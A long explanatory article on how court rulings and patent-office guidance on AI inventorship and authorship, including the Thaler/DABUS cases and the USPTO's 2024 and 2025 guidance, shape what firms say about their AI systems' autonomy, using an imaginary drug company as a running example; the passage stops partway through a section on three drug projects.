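# How legal rulings on AI authorship and inventorship shape what firms say about their systems' autonomy

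## What is at stake when a firm says its AI acted on its own?

Patent and copyright law in most countries protects only what a human invented or authored. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now design molecules, write software and draft reports, sometimes with a person directing each step and sometimes with hardly anyone involved. A firm that wants to own such output has to identify a person who made it. But some of the investors, customers, judges and regulators it deals with may prefer to hear that the system worked alone. How a firm describes its system can affect what it owns, how much money it can raise and who pays if something goes wrong.

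### Patents and copyrights

A patent covers an invention, such as a new machine, process or chemical compound. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) grants one only if the invention works, is new, is more than an obvious change to something that already exists, and comes with a clear description of how to make and use it. The owner can then stop others from making, using, selling or importing the invention in the United States, generally for 20 years from the filing date. The patent's claims, a series of numbered sentences, define exactly what the owner can forbid. A patent doesn't give its owner permission to make or sell the invention, so a firm with a patent on a drug may still need a rival's licence or a regulator's approval before selling it. A patent is also property that its owner can sell, license or mortgage, according to the USPTO.

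Copyright covers expression such as text, pictures, music and computer code. It begins without any application, as soon as an author fixes an original work in a lasting form. Only the owner may copy, adapt or distribute the work, or perform or display it in public. The right normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, copyright never covers ideas, methods or discoveries. If a firm publishes a paper about a new molecule, copyright lets it stop people from copying the paper, but not from making the molecule.

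Both rights start with a human being but reach the company by different routes. Patent rights belong first to the inventor, the person who conceived the claimed invention, and an employer has to obtain them from that person by agreement. Stanford University lost a U.S. Supreme Court case over this, *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011). Mark Holodniy, a research fellow, had agreed in writing to assign his inventions to Stanford. He then went to a small company, Cetus, to learn a technique for copying DNA, and signed an agreement there stating that he "do[es] hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of the visit. He and Cetus staff devised a way to measure HIV in blood. Stanford patented the method, Roche bought Cetus's rights and sold test kits, and Stanford sued Roche.

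An appeals court read the Stanford agreement as a promise to transfer rights later and the Cetus agreement as the transfer itself. Roche was therefore a co-owner, and Stanford could not sue it. Stanford argued that federal funding for its research had given it ownership automatically. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that American patent law has given the rights in an invention to the inventor since 1790, and that employment alone does not transfer them to the employer.

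The European Patent Office reasoned that a machine has no legal personality, so it can neither be an employee nor transfer a right, according to *AI Inventorship and the Emerging Global Consensus* (2026), a survey by the law firm Brooks Kushman. The UK Supreme Court held that owning the machine is no substitute for employment or a transfer of rights. The survey lists fifteen jurisdictions that exclude AI systems as inventors. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule around the world by naming his system DABUS as sole inventor.

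When an employee writes something as part of the job, the employer owns the copyright from the start, without a transfer. But the work must still have a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office treats a work as original only if a human created it independently and with at least a little creativity. If no human did, the work has no owner and anyone may copy it.

### An imaginary drug firm

Larkmoor Therapeutics is an imaginary company whose AI system designs drugs. Its scientists give the system a protein involved in a kidney disease and a list of requirements, such as that the drug must work as a pill and must not harm the liver. The system generates several million candidate molecules, scores them, orders the best few hundred from a contract laboratory, and uses the test results to design the next batch. After five rounds it proposes one molecule, LM-5. A Larkmoor chemist reads the system's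 summary and approves LM-5 for animal tests. The system also drafts the laboratory reports and writes some of the company's software.

Larkmoor wants a patent because it still has to pay for human trials, which most drugs fail. According to U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures reproduced on the website AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of candidates go on from the first phase, 33% from the second and 25% to 30% from the third. That leaves six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials. The third phase alone can involve 3,000 patients and take four years. A patent is Larkmoor's main way to stop a competitor from copying the molecule after Larkmoor has paid for the trials. Secrecy would help little, since anyone can buy a medicine and analyse it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues more generally that if the discoveries of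 autonomous systems get no legal protection, firms have less reason to pay for expensive validation, and more ideas go unexplored.

### Degrees of autonomy

Whether the system found LM-5 "on its own" is a matter of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents (systems that take actions, such as running code or placing orders) into five levels by the role left to the user. The levels would look like this at Larkmoor.

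| Level | User's role | What the Larkmoor chemist does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the search and draws the candidates; the system helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares a plan with the system, divides the tasks, and can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the system plans and runs the search |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential steps and helps when the system is stuck |
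| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can switch the system off |

The work on LM-5 sits at about level 4, which does not mean the system was more capable than one at level 2. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. They hold the model, its tools and the user's request constant and change only the user's role. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but little agency. To measure autonomy, they propose giving an agent a set of tasks with no help, then adding help in stages until it reaches a required score. The least help it needs to reach that score determines its level.

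The scale describes how a user and an agent usually work together, whereas a patent dispute concerns one molecule. A particular result is autonomous to the degree that the system produced it without a human choosing the specific content or solution. The level on the scale is an imperfect guide to that degree. A chemist at level 4 may approve twenty laboratory orders without choosing anything about the molecule, while a chemist at level 3 who is consulted only once may suggest the one structural change that makes the drug work.

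Everyday labels are even less precise. AI can help find a target in the body, design a molecule or predict how it will behave, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no agreed standard for how much of this makes a drug "AI-discovered". It lists zasocitinib as the candidate closest to FDA approval, with a decision due in early 2027. The label is disputed even for zasocitinib, because Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

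### Three separate questions

People who argue over whether "the AI did it" may be asking different questions. One is the factual question of what the system did and what people did. Another is whom the law accepts as the inventor or author. A third is who is liable if the result harms someone.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. When the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be human, it left aside the nature of invention and the rights of machines, writing, "We do not need to ponder these metaphysical matters" (quoted by Brooks Kushman). Larkmoor therefore could not cite that ruling as evidence that its chemists, rather than its system, found LM-5. Even with proof that the system found LM-5, a judge would still have to decide whether Larkmoor owes anything to a patient injured by the drug, since people at Larkmoor decided to test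 the molecule and sell it.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that authorship, inventorship and liability all assume that one can trace a work or a harmful act to a human. It argues that current agents undermine this assumption. Its example is an agent that researches a topic and writes a report. The user decides what the report is for, while the agent decides which sources to trust, how to weigh them and how to arrange the result. In the paper's view, the two contributions become impossible to separate.

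That seems too strong for Larkmoor. Its records would show which molecules the system proposed and whether anyone altered them. They would be less help in deciding who deserves credit for the idea, because the scientists' requirements had ruled out most possible molecules before the search began. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for detailed records of which human formulated the inventive concept, what the AI contributed, and whether the human contribution had scientific substance.

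### Seven audiences

Larkmoor has to describe its work to seven audiences.

- The patent office would like to hear that a named person conceived the molecule. In the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the office told examiners to reject claims in any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. Otherwise it generally presumes that the applicant has named the right people.
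- The copyright office would like to hear that a person made the creative choices in the reports and the software.
- Investors would like to hear that the system can find drugs again and again with few staff, and that Larkmoor securely owns what it finds. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, recommends treating uncertainty about who invented something as a separate risk and pricing it into the valuation.
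- Customers, such as a larger drug company that rents the system, would like to hear that it saves them months of skilled work and that they will own the results.
- Courts would like to hear which person made the decision in dispute, with records to prove it. In a patent suit that may mean who conceived LM-5, since accused infringers commonly argue that a patent is invalid. In an injury suit it may mean who judged the drug safe to sell.
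- Safety regulators would like to hear what the system can do without help and how people can check and stop it. They cannot count on finding this in public documents: *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 widely deployed agents, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.
- Scientists would like to hear exactly what the system did, and who vouches for the result. Editorial bodies refuse to list AI systems as authors because a system cannot be accountable for errors, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports.

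Some of these wishes conflict even within a single audience. An investor who is pleased that LM-5 needed almost no human thought should worry about the patent for the same reason. Not all customers like autonomy, either. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, cites growing evidence that consumers have strong ethical and aesthetic preferences for human-created works. That evidence concerns creative works, and a patient choosing a kidney drug may not care whether a human invented it.

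### How a legal category rewards a description

Suppose Larkmoor's managers write two summaries of the project. In one, the scientists chose the target, set the requirements, reviewed the result and approved it. In the other, the system searched millions of molecules, designed one that no chemist had thought of and chose the experiments that confirmed it. Every statement in both is true. A patent lawyer would still prefer to file the summary about the scientists, and a fundraiser would probably prefer to present the one about the system.

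When legal rights or duties depend on whether an act is called "human" or "autonomous", firms have a reason to use the description that benefits them. This can influence which true facts a firm mentions, and can also tempt it to overstate or understate its system's autonomy, meaning the system's independence from human choices. For patents, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that organisations may credit employees with broad inventive contributions to protect discoveries made largely by a machine. For copyright, *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* argues that producers have an incentive to conceal AI's role, because disclosing it could lose them the protection they need to make money from the work. Both arguments are based on the incentives that the rules create, which is weaker support than evidence of what firms do.

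Legal duties, like legal rights, can influence how a firm describes its system's autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the standard levels of driving automation as an example of how regulation can be based on such a scale. If stricter controls began at level 4, Larkmoor would have a reason to present its system as level 3. It might do so honestly, by giving the chemist a real say in the search, or it might add a consultation screen that she clicks through without reading. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4.

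The incentive weakens when an audience can check the firm's account and punish a false one. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) notes that if AI made an invention entirely and the applicant names people who contributed nothing as its inventors, a court could later invalidate the patent. Larkmoor would probably face that risk years after filing, once LM-5 was selling well enough for a competitor to pay lawyers to examine the laboratory records.

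## Can an AI system be named as an inventor?

Nearly every court and patent office that has considered whether an AI system can be named as an inventor has said no. The leading rulings all arose from Stephen Thaler's patent applications for two products that he said his AI system, DABUS, had invented without him.

### Thaler's applications

One product is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, with bulges on one surface matching dents on the other. The second is a flashing light that attracts attention in an emergency. Thaler filed the first British applications in October and November 2018 and stated on the forms that he was not the inventor.

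Thaler gave his reasons in a document attached to later forms, which the High Court quoted at length in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). He wrote that he had trained DABUS only in general knowledge of the field, and had not built it to solve any particular problem or given it special data. It had then, he said, conceived of the invention and identified it as new and important. He argued that if he had taught a person the same things and they had come up with the container, everyone would call that person the inventor. He accepted that a human might qualify in other cases, such as by writing a program to solve a specific problem, choosing the data skilfully or spotting that an output was inventive, but he denied having done any of these.

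Thaler and his collaborators also wanted a ruling that AI systems can make inventions and that the systems' owners can patent them, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). One collaborator, Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argued for Thaler in American and British courts. The lawyers Züst, Ling and colleagues (2025) add in *AI cannot be an inventor* that making money from the two products was not the main aim. This makes Thaler an unusual applicant, since a company like Larkmoor, the imaginary drug firm, would normally name a chemist as the inventor and take the patent.

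### What the courts decided

| Jurisdiction | Outcome | Thaler's claim that DABUS worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent granted in July 2021 with DABUS as inventor | No examination of substance |
| European Patent Office | Refused on appeal, December 2021 | Made no difference to the reasoning |
| Australia | Accepted in July 2021, reversed in April 2022 | High Court unwilling to take it at face value |
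| United States | Refused on appeal, August 2022 | Unchallenged |
| United Kingdom | Refused by the Supreme Court, December 2023 | Assumed to be true |
| Germany | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted as inventor, June 2024 | Rejected in general terms |
| Japan | Refused in January 2025, final in March 2026 | Undisputed |
| Canada | Refused by the Patent Appeal Board, June 2025 | Refusal based on the meaning of "inventor" |
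| Switzerland | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted as inventor, June 2025 | Rejected, with findings on what Thaler did |

In the United States, the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) concerned two patent applications in which Thaler had written, in place of the inventor's surname, that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He had also supplied the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf and a document that supposedly transferred DABUS's rights to him. The court decided the case on the meaning of "individual", the word the Patent Act has used to define an inventor since 2011. The U.S. Supreme Court had already held, in a case about another statute, that this word ordinarily means a human being. The judges found that the rest of the Patent Act fits this reading, since it requires an inventor to declare a belief about "himself or herself" and never uses "itself".

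Thaler replied that the Act allows "whoever" invents something to obtain a patent, and that the same word includes companies when they infringe patents. The Federal Circuit answered that the ability to infringe a patent does not show who can invent, and that "whoever" must still meet the definition of an inventor. The court expressly did not rule on inventions that people make with AI's help.

The British statute defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. An applicant must identify the person he believes to be the inventor and, if that is someone else, explain how he acquired the right to the patent. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that a deviser must be a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company. Thaler's fallback argument was accession, the doctrine by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. He claimed that he owned whatever DABUS produced because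 he owned DABUS. The court replied that accession applies to physical things produced by other physical things, and that an idea for a container is not a physical thing.

One judge in the court below, Lord Justice Birss, had sided with Thaler. He agreed that DABUS was not an inventor, but thought that Thaler had met the statute's requirements for applicants by honestly stating what he believed. In his view, the patent office should not decide whether that belief was legally sound. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported this reasoning before the Supreme Court. The justices rejected it because Thaler had identified no person at all, and this was not because he was unsure who the inventor was or mistaken about the facts.

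Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) reached the same result under a statute that does not define "inventor". It reasoned that the right to a patent exists only under the Patent Act, which creates it only when a natural person invents something. The court also noted that the Act requires the inventor's *shimei*, a human's full name, but lets an applicant give a *meishō*, the name of an organisation, instead. Thaler's Japanese version of the cow-and-calf argument, based on an owner's right to the "fruits" of property, also failed. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal on March 4, 2026, according to the Japanese software-law centre SOFTIC.

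The European Patent Office refused Thaler's applications in January 2020, and its Legal Board of Appeal upheld the refusal in decision J 8/20. The refusal rested on a machine's lack of legal personality, so the result would have been the same however independently DABUS had worked. Canada's Patent Appeal Board likewise held that an AI system cannot hold or assign rights, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board says AI cannot be an inventor*. GreyB's *Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI as an Inventor on a Patent* (2025) reports that Thaler has taken that decision to Canada's Federal Court, arguing that the meaning of "inventor" should evolve.

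Thaler's two successes came in July 2021, according to ITPro's *AI cannot be the inventor of patents, UK court rules*. An Australian judge held that an AI system could be an inventor, but a larger panel of the same court reversed him nine months later. The Australian statute, like the British one, gives a patent only to the inventor or to someone claiming through the inventor. In South Africa, Thaler obtained a patent that names DABUS as the inventor. The law firm Mishcon de Reya attributes this to South Africa's basic formal requirements for applications. The country's patent office does not examine whether an invention is new or who made it, so the patent is weak evidence that South African law accepts machine inventors.

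### Assuming autonomy and testing it

The British courts assumed, without finding, that DABUS had invented the container. The patent office had no power to challenge Thaler's factual statements, so every court took them as correct and decided only what followed in law. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the British ruling, warned that whether DABUS had created anything had "never been investigated". The American patent office chose not to challenge Thaler's account, so the Federal Circuit decided the case on his facts. In Japan neither side disputed that DABUS had worked autonomously. The judges there said they used the term "AI invention" for convenience, and they left undecided whether a machine's output can be an "invention" at all.

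Other courts were more sceptical. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) reports that Australia's High Court was unwilling to take Thaler's statements at face value. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, went further in *DABUS* (2024). It stated that, as far as science currently knows, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. It cited legal commentary and a 2019 study of AI and inventorship to support this, but did not examine how DABUS worked.

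The German statement is probably true, but it is so broad that it would probably still hold for a much more capable system, because somebody always builds the system, supplies it with data or switches it on. A system can depend on people in all these ways and still produce a solution that no human chose, as Larkmoor's system may have done with its drug candidate LM-5.

The Swiss court came closest to a finding about Thaler himself. According to Züst and colleagues, the court held that present AI systems cannot identify and solve technical problems without human intervention. It then found that Thaler had trained DABUS, provided data, received the output and determined that the result was patentable. The last finding contradicts his statement in Britain that the machine had recognised the novelty of its own work. Züst and colleagues mention no technical examination of DABUS, so the court may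 have inferred Thaler's role from his own description of the process.

Two courts thus started from opposite facts about applications from the same family. The London court started from Thaler's own statement that he had contributed nothing that counted, while the Swiss court treated him as having contributed enough to be the inventor, although he said otherwise. If Larkmoor told investors that courts had confirmed that AI can invent by itself, the judgments would not support the claim. The American and British rulings would not support a claim that courts had confirmed AI cannot invent by itself, either.

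### Naming a human who used the AI

Lord Kitchin wrote that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool", and that the outcome "might well have been different" if he had.

At the hearing, Kitchin asked the patent office's barrister, Stuart Baran, whether the office would have objected if Thaler had named himself. Baran said it would not. The office doesn't ask whether the named person or a colleague made the invention, or even whether the person exists. "We don't check the electoral roll," he said. The office may accept the form, but the patent might not survive a dispute in which somebody produced evidence about who devised the invention.

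In Germany, Thaler tested the point directly by asking for four different descriptions of the same invention:

- DABUS as the inventor, in care of Thaler. The court refused, because only a natural person can be an inventor.
- No inventor at all. The court refused, because the law requires one and it is always possible to find a human contributor.
- Thaler as the inventor, with a sentence in the patent's description stating that an AI called DABUS had created the invention. The court refused, because the sentence cast doubt on whether Thaler was the inventor.
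- Thaler as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court accepted this.

The last two versions could describe the same facts. In the rejected version, DABUS creates something, while in the accepted one, Thaler gets DABUS to generate it. The court's headnotes use the German verb *veranlasst*, meaning "caused" or "prompted", which requires no particular skill or effort (Bundesgerichtshof, 2024). The judges found that the note presented DABUS clearly enough as a means Thaler had used. They also called the note legally irrelevant, so including it makes no legal difference to an applicant.

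The court required the person's contribution to have significantly influenced the overall success, but it need not be inventive in itself. Contributions that didn't affect the solution don't count, nor do those made on another person's instructions. The Federal Court of Justice left open whether making or owning the system is enough. It listed other activities that might be necessary, such as special programming or training, starting the search that led to the invention, or checking and selecting from several results.

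At Larkmoor, the scientists who set the requirements for the kidney drug and launched the search would have a reasonable claim under this standard. The chemist who only read a summary and approved LM-5 would have a weaker claim, because it was the only molecule the system gave her. American law uses a harder test, which is whether a human conceived the invention.

German applicants must tell the patent office the truth, and Thaler objected that he was being forced to name someone he didn't consider the inventor. The court rejected this objection because a human who contributed significantly is an inventor in law, so an applicant can truthfully name that person even if he believes the AI made the main contribution. A German patent can therefore name a chemist even when the AI system did most of the work, and an investor who reads the patent learns little about how autonomous the system was.

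The Swiss ruling has a similar effect. Thaler asked the Federal Administrative Court to recognise DABUS as the inventor or, failing that, to allow a patent that named no inventor or named him. The court granted only the last request, and the Swiss patent office had to resume its examination with Thaler as the inventor. According to the court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person qualifies as an inventor by contributing substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognising the result as a patentable invention and applying for the patent. The ruling was open to appeal.

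### Thaler changes his account in Britain

When Thaler lost in the Supreme Court, he still had a British divisional application pending, which is an application split off from an earlier one to keep the earlier filing date. On December 22, 2023, two days after the judgment, he filed a new form for it, naming himself as the inventor.

Thaler still maintained that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously, and he added a statement saying so to the first page of the application. In an attached explanation, he wrote that he owned, built, trained and used DABUS but was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The patent office's hearing officer rejected the form because the file showed that Thaler had never believed he was the inventor.

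On appeal, Thaler said that his view of the facts had not changed, but that the Supreme Court had changed his understanding of the law. Michael Tappin, the deputy judge who decided the appeal in September 2025, found this hard to follow, because the Supreme Court had confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor but had not changed what makes a human an inventor. He still accepted that Thaler's belief might have changed, so he set aside the earlier forms and considered only the papers filed together on December 22. He found that they clearly identified DABUS as the deviser, which made the claim that Thaler was the inventor "obviously defective". Tappin compared it to a form on which an employer lists himself as the inventor and then writes that an employee, Dr X, devised the invention.

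Abbott, who argued this part of the appeal, referred the judge, Tappin, to the German and Swiss decisions. Tappin found them interesting but noted that they arose under different legislation. The German court had refused nearly the same combination of a form naming Thaler and a description crediting DABUS.

Thaler also complained that he was suffering for his openness, because an applicant who named himself and kept quiet about the AI would have met no objection. The judge called this "no doubt correct" but said it should not sway him. He thought a duty to identify AI-generated inventions might be worth others considering. Bosse (2025), in *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*, likewise saw no basis for the court to step in unless Parliament or the patent office introduced such a duty.

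The divisional was also defective because Thaler had filed it after the earlier application lapsed. In November 2025 the High Court refused him permission to appeal, but he could still ask the Court of Appeal directly. His new lawyers had argued that the office should read only the form and ignore the attached explanation. They had also proposed defining an inventor as whoever causes a new thing to be made, which is close to the wording that succeeded in Germany.

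Thaler lost because he gave both accounts in one filing. Tappin expressly left open whether the office may hold an applicant to statements in related applications, so the case does not establish that an applicant can never change his account. But the office's check of a form is the most lenient test a patent faces. When people dispute inventorship in court, the judge weighs evidence about who came up with the idea. That evidence could include a press release in which Larkmoor credited its system with designing LM-5, even if the patent office had never seen it.

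### The case for naming the machine

Abbott and Thaler's other lawyers have defended naming AI systems as inventors on grounds of incentives and accuracy. They argue that patents on what AI systems invent would reward people for building and using inventive machines, and would encourage owners to publish the results rather than keep them secret.

Thaler argued in Japan that requiring a human inventor would lead more applicants to name people who invented nothing. He added that such patents would be hard to cancel. Under Japanese law, only the person entitled to the patent can ask the patent office to invalidate it as misappropriated, and no such person exists when a machine made the invention.

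The courts mostly declined to weigh these arguments. The Federal Circuit called them speculative and said they had no basis in the statute's text. The UK Supreme Court said that whether machine-generated advances should be patentable was a policy question outside the appeal. It endorsed a lower-court judge's view that Parliament did not have such machines in mind when it passed the 1977 Act and would have to amend it to cover them.

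The Intellectual Property High Court gave the fullest reply. It reasoned that patents are an instrument of industrial policy, so the legislature should decide whether AI inventions deserve them and whether the usual 20 years of exclusive rights would suit such inventions. It cited a 2016 report in which a Japanese government committee warned against treating works created by AI like works created by people, because AI could generate far more material than humans can and those who control it might monopolise a vast amount of knowledge. The judges acknowledged a gap in the existing law on false naming, but pointed out that the patent office can reject a misappropriated application and that a company accused of infringement can raise the same defect in its defence.

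The German and Swiss rulings weaken the argument from incentives. Someone who trains an inventive machine, runs it and recognises a useful result can probably obtain a patent in either country by naming themselves as the inventor, so the reward Abbott wants for building such machines is largely available without an AI inventor. The rulings don't weaken the argument from accuracy, because the German and British offices accept a plausible human name without checking it.

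Naming the machine would not by itself make the record accurate, though. No patent office verified Thaler's account of DABUS, yet South Africa's register credits the system with an invention. If other countries accepted AI inventors without checking such accounts, a firm that wanted to impress investors could list its system as the inventor of something its engineers had designed, and the patent would appear to confirm the claim.

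## How much must a human contribute to patent what an AI proposed?

To patent LM-5 in the United States, Larkmoor would have to show that a person conceived the molecule itself, which is harder than showing the kind of contribution that satisfied the German and Swiss courts.

### The conception test

The Federal Circuit defines conception as forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", in the form in which people will use it. The case law that the USPTO collected in its November 2025 guidance amounts to four steps for each claim in a patent:

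1. List the claim's limitations, which are the features that something must have for the claim to cover it. A claim to LM-5 would have one main limitation, the structure of the molecule.
2. Ask whether a person had all of those features in mind. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.
3. Ask whether someone with ordinary skill in the field could then have made the invention without extensive research or experiments.
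4. Check whether the person could describe the invention in detail, because a court has no other objective way to tell what was in anyone's mind.

An inventor doesn't need to know that the idea will work. In *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), scientists at a drug company had thought of treating HIV with AZT, an existing compound. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health then confirmed in a model system that AZT acted against the virus. The Federal Circuit held that the government researchers were not co-inventors, because they had only confirmed an idea that was already complete. In 2025 the court reaffirmed the principle in a dispute over the gene-editing technique CRISPR, holding that scientists could have fully conceived their method even if they doubted it would work in plant and animal cells.

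Larkmoor's doubts about whether LM-5 will succeed in trials would not harm its patent. But the patent office's appeal board held in *Ex parte Smernoff* (1982) that a person who merely proposes a problem is not necessarily the inventor of its solution, so asking the system for a pill that treats a kidney disease and spares the liver would not make anyone the inventor of LM-5.

Many cases fall between these limits. Two disputes between chemists closely resemble Larkmoor's situation. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), MacMillan had screened compounds and was the first to confirm that a particular structure was active. He lost because Moffett had already conceived that structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had yet conceived the active compound, so the researcher who identified the active structure among several was its inventor.

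Which of these cases fits an AI's output depends on whether a machine can conceive an invention. If it can, anyone who tests the machine's molecule is in MacMillan's position. If conception happens only in a human mind, as the Federal Circuit's definition suggests, nobody conceived the molecule before a person recognised it, and that person looks more like the winner in *Bergendahl*. Even so, the Larkmoor chemist would have a problem, because the system, not she, picked LM-5 out of the candidates.

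In a case described in Mondaq's *When Is Your Patent Yours and When Is It Yours to Lose*, a Chinese factory supplied a composition to a man who later discovered that pressure activated it, and the patent named him as the inventor. Judge Castner held the patent invalid because the man had taken no part in conceiving the key feature, and discovering it afterwards did not make it his idea. If a court treated an AI system like that factory, a chemist who received a finished molecule and then worked out why it was so effective would not be its inventor.

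### Joint inventors and the Pannu factors

People who invent something together need not each have conceived all of it. In *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998), the Federal Circuit set out three requirements, now called the Pannu factors, for each joint inventor. The person must:

- contribute in some significant way to conceiving the invention or to reducing it to practice, which means making it work;
- make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention; and
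- do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

A contribution can meet this test without including the final product. In *Falana v. Kent State University* (2012), the patent claimed a set of compounds, and a chemist named Falana had devised a specific method of making them. The court held that his method was a significant enough part of the conception of the compounds to meet the test. By contrast, Vanderbilt University failed to have its researchers added as inventors on the patent for tadalafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction. They had done related work, but the evidence did not show that the named inventors had relied on it in conceiving the compound.

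An AI system that proposes both a molecule and a way to make it contributes at least as much as Falana did, so it would probably pass this test if it were a person. After the Federal Circuit ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that an inventor must be human, the patent office had to decide how such a contribution affects whether the people who worked with the system qualify as inventors.

### The patent office's two answers

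The office's first guidance on the subject, of February 13, 2024, applied the Pannu factors to a person working with an AI system as if the system were a colleague. At least one human had to contribute significantly to each claim. IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024) quotes the office's reasoning that "inventorship analysis should focus on human contributions" because patents exist to reward human ingenuity. Merely owning or supplying the system did not make anyone an inventor.

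On November 28, 2025, under a new director, John Squires, the office withdrew this guidance entirely. It now uses the Pannu factors only to assess joint inventorship among humans. An AI system is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor, so when one person works with an AI there is no joint inventorship to assess. The office now classes AI systems with laboratory equipment, software and research databases. Examiners apply only the ordinary test of whether the person conceived the invention.

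Suppose a Larkmoor chemist had designed the core of LM-5 and the system had added the side chain that made the molecule safe for the liver. Under the 2024 guidance, her work on the core could have been enough if it was a significant contribution to the claimed molecule. Under the 2025 guidance, she would need to have conceived the complete molecule, including the side chain.

This looks stricter, but the new guidance also allows a human inventor to use ideas that an AI generates. It doesn't specify how much of the solution can come from the AI before the human no longer counts as having conceived it. Lawyers have read the standard differently. Fox Rothschild's *AI-Generated Inventions* interprets it as requiring at least one human to have contributed to the conception of each claim. The patent attorneys Rich and Borella warn that an inventor may have to prove conception of every element of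 every claim. The chemist with the core and the side chain might qualify as an inventor under Fox Rothschild's reading but not under Rich and Borella's.

Rich and Borella think the change in tone may matter more than the change in the test. Because both documents rest on the same precedents, they attribute the revision to a change of administration rather than a change in the law. They think examiners are now meant to interpret those precedents in favour of granting patents.

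### What examiners leave unchecked

The 2024 guidance also included the office's presumption that applicants have named the right inventors. Rich and Borella expect the office to consider inventorship only rarely, either before granting a patent or when reviewing one afterwards. An applicant who names a human inventor and does not mention the AI will usually face no questions about inventorship until somebody has a reason to dispute the patent.

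An American application can usually claim the filing date of an earlier foreign one. If the foreign application names a person and an AI system as joint inventors, the American form must list only the person. If it names only an AI system, the office refuses the earlier date. Suppose Larkmoor filed first in a country that accepted the system and a chemist as co-inventors. It would then have to name only the chemist in the United States, and the two countries' records would list different inventors for the same molecule.

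Lawyers have adapted their advice to these rules. *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance*, by a partner at the law firm Manatt, tells patent drafters to avoid describing AI as the "Decision-Maker" or implying that it conceived parts of a claim by itself. It recommends building a "strong conception narrative" about how human insight guided the work, or how the inventors selected, modified or rejected the AI's outputs. It also advises firms to train inventors in how to discuss their use of AI.

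The advice is more direct evidence of the incentive than a general argument about what firms stand to gain, because it concerns the choice of words. It doesn't show that firms follow it, or that those who do are misleading anyone. A chemist who rejected forty of the system's molecules for good reasons would want the patent to mention it. But the same advice would also suit a firm whose chemist had rejected none, and an examiner probably wouldn't notice the difference.

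The presumption does not bind a court in the same way. Once a patent owner sues, the accused infringer can demand documents and question the inventors under oath. Manatt tells litigators to expect demands for AI logs, test outputs and internal records of what the AI did. The owner then has reason to understate the system's autonomy, while the accused infringer has reason to overstate it.

Investors and licensees can also question inventorship before any lawsuit. A large drug company negotiating for rights to LM-5 could insist on evidence of who invented it, and Larkmoor could not rely on the patent office's presumption in reply.

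### Three drug projects

Several published projects show how hard it can be to separate the human contribution from the AI's. The published accounts don't give all the facts or include testimony from the researchers, so they can illustrate how the conception test might apply but can't establish who invented anything.

| Project | What people chose | What the AI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Adalimumab for Castleman's disease | A promising target in the body; the instruction to score approved drugs against diseases | A ranking that put adalimumab first for this disease |
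| The antibiotic DN1 | The problem, the criteria for judging candidates and, apparently, a focus on compounds that chemists could test | Nearly 30 million structures, including DN1, and at least part of the selection of 22 for synthesis |
| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | The regions of the target to which the drug should bind | The target itself, and structures optimised for binding, novelty and suitability as a medicine |

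Adalimumab is an old drug for arthritis and other conditions, so a patent could cover only its new use. Melanie Mumau and colleagues reported in 2025 that people had identified a protein called tumour necrosis factor as a promising target in idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease, a rare and dangerous lymph node disorder. In parallel, an AI system estimated how likely each approved drug was to treat each disease. It ranked adalimumab highest for this one, and a patient for whom other treatments had failed went into long-term remission after taking it.

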